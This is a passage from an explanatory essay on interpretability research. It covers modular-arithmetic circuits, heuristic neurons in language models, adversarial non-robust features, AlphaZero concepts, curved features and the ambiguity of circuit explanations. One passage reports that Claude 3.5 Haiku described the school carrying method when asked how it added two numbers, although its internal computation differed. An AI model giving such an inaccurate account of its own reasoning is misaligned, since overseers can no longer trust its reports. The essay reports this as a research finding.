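| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 2, and the closest wrong answers score 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would score about −2.

Few descriptions of a trained network are as short and as well supported by tests as this one. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the five circles, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed everything at the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

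In the same analysis, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss using only the five circles, and again using everything except them. The circles improved steadily while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, while weight decay was removing the memorised cases. For thousands of steps, therefore, the network contained both the memorised cases and most of a rule, but its answers gave little sign of the rule.

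Someone looking for the method children learn, with carried digits, would have found nothing. Here the opacity came from an unfamiliar algorithm, and it largely disappeared once researchers had the right idea. Multiplication on a clock face was similar. Researchers who looked for circles in networks trained on it found every possible frequency in use, so these networks seemed to have learned something less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the circles were there, but with the numbers in a different order.

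Arithmetic on a clock with seven hours shows how this works. Starting from 1, repeatedly multiplying by 3 and keeping only the remainder after division by 7 gives 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. In this list, 6 is third and 5 is fifth. Their positions add up to 8, which is position 2 on a circle of six. The number in position 2 is 2, which is also the remainder when 6 × 5 = 30 is divided by 7. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their positions, so the network can use the same kind of rotation as before. The apparent mess came from a method of analysis suited to adding the numbers themselves.

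### Two algorithms or one?

Similar networks may learn different algorithms for the same task, so deciphering one may not be enough. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers trained to add two numbers on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. The other had fixed attention that gave both numbers equal weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention seemed to add the angles.

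The other network seemed to use the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 2, 9 + 6 and 10 + 5 all equal 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies near the rim, towards 1:30. The midpoints of the other two pairs lie on the opposite side, towards 7:30. All three are on one straight line through the centre, and every possible answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by checking which line is nearest to the midpoint, or equivalently, which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it. Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza algorithm and the addition of angles the clock.

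The pizza method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. The score for the right answer shrinks as the numbers get further apart on the clock. It is multiplied by 0.97 for 1 and 2, but by 0.26 for 10 and 5. The network with fixed attention showed this pattern. When the researchers isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another.

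Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not use circles. If networks trained on addition can differ this much, an explanation of one language model might not apply to another.

Two later papers, which share most of their authors, dispute this conclusion. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the clock and the pizza as versions of a single, more general procedure. Each circle narrows the answer to a few candidates, and the network chooses the candidate that all the circles have in common. In the table above, the circle with 30° steps gives 2, 3 and 4, and the circle with 150° steps gives 3, 8 and 10,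 so the network chooses 3. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. They predicted that the number of circles would grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and this held for networks of several designs.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons that use the same circle and analysed each group as a whole. In both networks, the summed inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that midpoints produce. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

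This is good evidence that the two networks are more alike than they first seemed. They still differed on Zhong and colleagues' measures, so part of the dispute is about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms. That depends on what the description is for. The general procedure is better for predicting how many circles a new network will have, but to predict which sums a particular network will get wrong, we need to know how strongly its scores depend on the distance between the numbers. Researchers took more than two years to learn this much about networks that only add two numbers.

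Some regularities are less controversial. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circular structure in networks trained on modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of trigonometry in an image generator that did modular addition with pictures instead of numbers.

### Rough rules in language models

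A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, and the method it learns is much less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. To find the neurons that matter for arithmetic, they replaced each neuron's activation on one problem with its activation on another and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce the right answers.

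Most of these neurons seem to apply a rough rule, or heuristic. On 226 − 68, for example, one active neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when both numbers are the same, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. No single rule gives the answer, but a combination can. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

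Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. This shows that the rule labels identify something the model uses, but the labels are approximate. The researchers drew up the list of rules themselves, and they counted a neuron as a match if the sums that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covered.

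The model's mistakes show why such a system is hard to explain. The sums it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker. No missing or faulty rule accounts for such a mistake. Predicting it would require knowing the strengths of a very large number of small contributions, which a list of rules leaves out.

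Nikankin and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello relies on many heuristics. A person would use one rule for the whole board, but one of the network's heuristics applies only when a player has just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

A collection of rough rules may not be very different from an algorithm. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which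 was not how it had done the sum.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues cite this result as evidence of heuristics rather than a proper algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists it among the structured, algorithmic mechanisms and describes the general question as open. Both descriptions are defensible, since estimating the size and working out the last digit separately is a sound method as long as the estimate is never off by more than about 5.

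Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The position around the helix repeats with each turn, so it can represent a property such as the last digit, while the height represents size. They propose that the models add numbers by rotating this helix, much as the clock algorithm does. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that such repeating features are only part of the mechanism. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because a rule such as "the result ends in 8" picks out one position on a circle with ten steps. A bag of heuristics could therefore include most of the clock algorithm along with other rules.

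### One picture, two networks

Kumar and colleagues think rough rules are a symptom of a wider problem with the way networks learn. Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which makes the inside of the network unusually easy to inspect.

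One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. The program then made random changes to the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons. The other network had the same layout but started with random weights, and Kumar and colleagues trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull.

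The two skulls look identical, but the networks that produce them differ internally. In the evolved network, the left and right halves of the neurons' pictures match from an early layer onwards, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are a patchwork, with no symmetry before the output. Changing any of its weights distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning.

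A neuron that applies a bell curve to the horizontal position has the same activation three pixels left of the centre as three pixels right of it. If later neurons receive the horizontal position only from this neuron, they must treat both sides alike, so when the network draws a pair of eyes, changing one also changes the other. A network can draw the same eyes with separate neurons for each side, but then it stores the eye twice, and changing one copy does not affect the other.

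Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, including in large language models, and that superposition and polysemantic neurons probably result from them. If they are right, a researcher who has explained how a model counts bricks might have to start again to explain how it counts apples.

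The experiment supports a much narrower claim. The training data covered every pixel of the picture, so neither network had to handle anything new. A single skull also provides far less evidence of symmetry than a language model's training text provides of addition, since the text contains sums in many different contexts. Kumar and colleagues say that a network trained on a great many skulls might learn one rule for both sides, perhaps through something like grokking, and they suggest testing this.

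It is also unclear why the evolved network is so orderly. It grew from a small network, and its ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull. In earlier work, the same evolutionary program produced more bloated networks when it had a fixed picture to copy, so having a fixed goal may matter more than using gradient descent. Human choice may also explain the order, since people picked every ancestor of the skull by eye, and people like symmetry and recognisable parts. Selecting for what people notice might produce networks that people can read, which would tell us little about training without such selection.

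Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network only looked disordered because of a rotation, which can make separate features look mixed. They found the main directions of variation in each layer, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still produced meaningful variations. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the disorder, although the multiplication networks show that order can be hidden in other ways.

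Another reply is that gradient descent does not always have this effect, since it also produced Cammarata's readable image network. But a network can have readable neurons and still do the same job several times. Cammarata's narrow layer replaced ten curve detectors with one, and it is not obvious whether the ten were a fracture or a useful division of labour.

Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behaviour to study language models. In all three tries, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and for animals. GPT-4 answered correctly, which could mean that the mechanisms had merged or that each had improved.

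*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested this kind of inference directly by giving three Llama models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format made a large difference to multiplication, where Llama 3 8B got 97% of problems right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. Yet a core of neurons mattered in all three formats, whereas separate mechanisms should have relied on different neurons. Keeping only these core neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction.

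The researchers then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but got wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. A model can therefore succeed in one format and fail in another while using the same neurons, so GPT-3's trouble with geese is weak evidence of a fracture.

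The result shows that the formats share a final stage, but the model could still be fractured earlier, with separate stages for different formats. The copied activations came from late layers, where a simple decoder can already read the answer, so the experiment may have worked largely by copying over the right answer. Naganna and colleagues also found that only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in every format, although the sets overlapped much more than expected by chance.

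Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku offers a different kind of evidence for shared parts. The feature that adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model was working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was using the feature to add. But before adding, the model has to recognise that it needs to add and find the right numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues have not worked out how it does this in such varied contexts. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the attention circuit that gathers the numbers for a plain sum failed on word problems and code. If models do have separate mechanisms for the same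 arithmetic, they are most likely to be in these earlier steps.

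## Tasks with no short description and concepts people do not have

Researchers who study how a network adds have some idea of what to look for, because addition has a short rule. No short rule is known for tasks such as recognising a face or playing the board game Go, so a network that does one of them well might still be hard to explain even if each of its neurons had one clear function.

### Skills that may not compress

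In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that a competent network may have no description that is both faithful and short enough for a person to hold in mind. They contrasted tic-tac-toe with Go. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, such as completing a line if you can, blocking your opponent's line if you must, and making two threats at once. Nobody has found such a list for Go. Players have many proverbs, but someone who followed only those would lose to a strong network, so the proverbs must leave out much of what makes the network strong.

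A counting argument shows that some tasks cannot have a short description. Suppose a task takes 20 yes-or-no facts as input and outputs yes or no. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, so a full table of answers takes about a million bits. A page of text holds roughly 24,000 bits. There are far more possible tables than possible pages, so almost none of these tasks has a one-page description.

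This doesn't show that Go is such a task. Most of those tables are random, and nobody could learn a random table from examples. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so a network that plays well in positions it has never met has compressed the game enormously. Lillicrap and Kording claim that the compression stops while the result is still far too large for people to understand.

A short description doesn't guarantee understanding, either. *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes a program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to its end. The program can be described in a paragraph and anyone can see how it works, although no real computer could finish running it. Its opponents would still not understand why a particular move was good, because the reason lies in the huge tree of positions it searches.

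For tic-tac-toe, all the relevant kinds of description exist:

| Description of perfect play | Length | Work for the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Table of best moves | at most 765 positions, ignoring rotations and reflections | one look-up |
| Search to the end of every game | a few lines | 255,168 games |
| Rules (win, block, make two threats, …) | about eight rules | a glance at the board |

People understand tic-tac-toe through eight rules for choosing moves, which are both short and quick to use. For Go, they have a short search program that would take too long to finish, and large networks that run quickly. There may be no rules for Go that are both short and quick to use. But the failure to find them is weak evidence that they don't exist, since networks trained on modular multiplication also seemed to have no pattern until somebody reordered the numbers.

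*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence on computing power into a measure of information. The paper addresses a puzzle about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of the game and the training algorithm are both short, so classical information theory implies that the large network they produce contains almost no information. The paper instead proposes epiplexity, which measures the information in the model that describes the data most briefly within a fixed limit on computing time.

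Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to a simple rule, is one example in this theory. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rule to predict the grid. An observer with less power is better off learning what kinds of moving objects appear and how they behave, which takes longer to write down than the rule. A description of skill at Go could be long for the same reason. However, the theory's observers are computer programs, and people differ from them in memory, speed and the concepts they have.

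### A long manual can still be usable

A long description is less of a problem if readers need only a small part of it at a time. If a network consists of 10,000 mechanisms that each take a page to describe, and any one answer uses 20 of them, then readers need only 20 of the 10,000 pages to understand that answer.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for mechanisms of this kind by splitting a network's weights into a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed for each input. It notes that a neuron-by-neuron description is already perfectly accurate, but longer than necessary because it ignores the network's underlying structure. The components would have to be large. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token, so if 20 components did the same work without overlapping, each would replace about 14,000 neurons. Nobody knows whether large models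 can be divided into so few separate components.

The shortest description may also not be the most readable. A compressed file of a novel, for example, is shorter than the novel, but nobody can read it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging an explanation partly by its length, counting both the parts and the way they fit together. But it concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model human readers poorly.

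A manual can also describe every mechanism and still omit what the reader wants to know. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early. Nothing in the program represented that tendency, which resulted from many parts working together. Someone might notice it by watching a few games, but would not find it by searching the program's manual for "queen".

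### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how a network learns. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. The learning rule should therefore be much easier to understand than the weights it produces.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is already emerging, and calls it learning mechanics. The paper notes that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers know the update rule and can record every weight at every step. It attributes the difficulty to complexity and proposes predicting coarse averages, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

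One case they list as solvable is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no ReLUs. In the smallest version the output is a × b × the input, and training has to bring the product u = ab up to a target strength s. If both weights start out small and equal, and the loss is half the squared error, very small steps of gradient descent give

growth rate of u = 2u(s − u)

The product u grows slowly, then fast, and levels off at s, the strength of the pattern. If u starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 is halfway learned after 1.9 units of time, and one of strength 1 after 3.5. A theorist can therefore predict, without inspecting the finished network, that a network with many such pairs of weights will learn the strongest patterns first.

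But knowing a short learning rule, like knowing the short chess program, doesn't reveal what it will produce. A theory of averages might predict how strong a Go network will become without explaining any of its moves. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of finished networks to biology, and expect each to help the other. In Stein and Raidl's terms, learning mechanics could greatly reduce learning opacity but leave much of the prediction opacity in place.

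### Patterns that people do not see

Some of what a network learns may be invisible to people. For example, photographs of cats and dogs might each have 10,000 pixels, with every pixel on average 0.01 brighter if the photograph shows a cat and 0.01 darker if it shows a dog. If each pixel also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1, a single pixel is almost useless for telling the animals apart. But the sum of all the pixels averages 100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right answer 84% of the time, even though a person would not notice the pattern. An attacker can reverse the averages by shifting every pixel by 0.02 in the wrong direction, which a person would not notice either, and the sign is then right only 16% of the time.

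Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such a pattern a non-robust feature. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, then

usefulness = the average of y × f(x)

A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst possible small change to every input. In the example, the attack lowers the average from 0.71 to −0.71. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

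Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain non-robust features. They changed training photographs very slightly, so that an existing network put each one in a new class, and then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, these looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on them and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and part of ImageNet, a larger collection.

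| Training photographs | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because every dog in its training set might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned from the invisible changes, and those changes must resemble something in ordinary photographs.

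Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models depend on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and confirmed it, getting 62.0% and 33.4%. They also complicated its conclusion by separating attacks that use real patterns in the data from "bugs", which exploit a quirk of one network. To tell them apart, they trained four more networks from different random starts and checked whether an attack on the first network also changed the answers of the others. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of the brightness range, about 40% of successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. At 8/255, that share fell to 0.2%.

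When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks designed to fool only one network, the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. A bug therefore tells us almost nothing about cats or dogs, and an explanation should describe it as a fault, not as an unfamiliar concept. (Interference between overlapping features, discussed earlier, is another possible source of such faults.)

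Even the real patterns may be less alien than they first appeared. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are entangled with features people recognise, or are small pieces of them, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found these patterns much less useful to networks that learn without labels, so they may partly be shortcuts that suit one style of training.

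Non-robust features are also hard to remove from the data. Ilyas and colleagues made a second dataset by altering photographs to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on this dataset produced some resistance. In Crawford and colleagues' version, however, the resulting network was right only 2.0% of the time under attacks of size 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacked photographs. Most of the successful attacks again used non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues infer that robust features contain non-robust ones, and that the features a network uses depend on both the images and how the network processes them.

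Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion about explanations is also too strong, because people can understand things they cannot see, as astronomers do when they explain infrared images. In the cat and dog example, one sentence would describe the pattern if the signs of the 10,000 tiny shifts alternated from column to column, but if the signs followed no order, the description would have to list all 10,000. The relabelling experiments show that invisible patterns predict the label, but they do not show how long a description of those patterns would have to be.

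### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A network might also use concepts that people could understand but have not thought of. Chess is a good place to look for them because people have studied it for centuries and machines now play it far better than people do. Some of AlphaZero's concepts are familiar. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games.

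Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people do not have. When AlphaZero selects a move, it also examines lines of play that it does not choose. To find each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues looked for directions in activation space along which the positions in the chosen line score higher than those in the rejected lines. Among the directions that fit, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute coordinates, which tends to leave most coordinates at zero.

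They focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's own games used more dimensions than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers the figures were 8,269 and 7,857, even though the board positions fed into the network were no more varied. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- A concept had to be teachable. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
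- A concept had to be new. The researchers tried to rebuild its direction from the main directions in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

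| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

With four grandmasters and about a hundred answers, this study is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The experiment with the weaker AlphaZero controlled for general learning by training some copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those copies improved less. The grandmaster study had no such control. A second group of players could provide one by studying equally surprising AlphaZero moves that illustrate other concepts, then attempting the same final puzzles.

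The puzzles also show how hard it is to say what a concept is. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

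So the grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that nobody can define. Such a concept would be useful to a chess player, but it wouldn't meet the standard of having a short description that stays correct under intervention. The study also provides little evidence about concepts that people could never learn, because its first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples.

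### Features that curve

Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept lies along a single direction, and acknowledged that they may have missed concepts that do not. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects many features that do not fit this assumption. Language models represent the days of the week and the months as loops, and the years of history as a curve. They also use a curve to represent the number of characters already in a line of text, a count they need in order to break lines at a fixed width.

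Arranging positions along a curve in activation space lets a weighted sum of the activations single out a position in the middle. If the positions lay along a straight line, any weighted sum would be highest at one end or the other. For example, if the seven days of the week sit at equal steps around a circle, the weighted sum that picks out Wednesday is 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and negative on the other four days. The circle also lets a network count forward by rotation, as in addition on a clock face.

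The circle of days looks just like the polygons in the toy models of superposition, where unrelated features share a plane to save space. But the days follow calendar order around the circle, whereas the unrelated features in a polygon could swap corners without making the network any worse. A researcher who assumes that every direction is a separate feature would miss this difference.

Sparse autoencoders make that assumption, because they rebuild each point from positive amounts of a few learned directions. Many versions penalise the sum of those amounts. Suppose a model represents the time of day on a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder has four directions for it: midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. To rebuild 3 a.m., it needs 0.71 of midnight and 0.71 of 6 a.m., for a total of 1.41. With twelve evenly spaced directions, the total is never more than 1.04. Adding directions keeps reducing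 the penalty, so the autoencoder tends to split the circle into as many pieces as its total number of directions allows. Each piece might get a correct label, such as "around 2 a.m.", but no label would mention the circle, and the number of pieces would depend on how many directions the autoencoder has.

Goodfire found a real case of this in a language model, a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder represented the curve with 23 features, whose automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, and human evolutionary history. It would be hard to guess from these labels that the model was representing rhyme.

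Curves also matter when researchers try to change what a model does. On the circle of days, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where there are no days. Goodfire tested the effect of leaving a curve in a small model that predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley and represents the car's position as a point on a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled, or the car jumped to a different place because the line crossed another part of the curve.

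The car's world is very simple, and Goodfire's examples don't show what share of a large model's features are curved. Goodfire also reports that researchers can reconstruct curves from the features of a sparse autoencoder, so breaking a curve into pieces doesn't necessarily destroy it. But they first have to work out which of the many thousands of features belong to the same curve, and the labels may not help much.

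## Why having every number does not settle the explanation

Researchers with full access to a network may still be unable to tell which explanation of it is right, because incompatible explanations can pass the same tests and because the features and circuits they find depend partly on the tools they use.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

The function "exclusive or" (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two neurons are enough to compute it:

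R = max(0, a + b)

S = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

output = 3R − 4S

| Inputs | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If we count R as on above 0.5 and S as on above 1, one explanation is that R detects "at least one input is 1", S detects "both are 1", and the output is on when R is on but S is off. If we instead count R as on above 1.5 and S as on above 0.25, their roles are reversed. Both explanations fit every row of the table, but they differ on which neuron detects "both are 1".

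An interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations. It copies a neuron's activation from one input into the network's run on another. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, and we replace R's activation with its value from the case where both inputs are 1. R rises from 1 to 2 and the output rises from 1 to 4, which still counts as on. The first explanation predicts this, because R was already on. The second predicts that the output will switch off, because R now signals "both". The first explanation passes every test of this kind on this network.

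In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR and exhaustively listed its possible explanations. They found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Interchange interventions did not single out one explanation either. The researchers tested only two algorithms for XOR, but found 159 ways of locating one or the other in the network that passed every intervention, and these included both algorithms.

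When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the rule that every neuron must be labelled as a logic gate. In the example, "R is the sum of the inputs" describes R better than either label, and it predicts R's exact activations. The task also has only four possible inputs, which limits what any test can rule out. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, so networks with less spare capacity may be less ambiguous. Language models perform far more tasks, but they also have far more neurons, and nobody can list all their circuits.

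### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that having more than one explanation of a network is not a problem. On this view, if two explanations are equally good for predicting and controlling the network, researchers can use whichever is more convenient. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions.

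This reply works only for purposes that the tests cover. Either explanation of the XOR network correctly predicts its answers, but someone who wanted to disable the detector for "both" would need to know which neuron it was. Two explanations of a language model might agree on every input in an audit and disagree about a rare input that the audit missed. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since in Méloux and colleagues' experiments several explanations were equally simple.

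The same question arises for language models. Cammarata's essay describes a group of 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B that affect its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model normally answers "Scar", but without these neurons it answers "Simba", a character it has to identify on the way to the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and 20 two-step questions. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one.

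Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preference in one of the models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. So if removing a group of neurons changes the answer, the group matters, but some of its neurons may be unnecessary, and removing a different group might also change the answer.

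Researchers disagree about whether different circuits amount to different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with identical functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, the choice between them may matter little. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

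Narrower claims are easier to settle. A transformer's attention is made up of parallel units called attention heads. The claim that some set of at most three heads carries the answer is either true or false, however many such sets exist. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test claims about circuits with a fixed limit on the chance of error. The method confirmed 220 of 223 claims in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

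Sometimes the smallest set of attention heads that is enough for a task is even unique. He and colleagues studied five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seeds, which determine details such as the starting weights. The task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In each model, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was enough to carry the answer. However, the size of the smallest set depended on the required success rate, and at 95% some of the models needed three heads.

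### Features that depend on the starting weights

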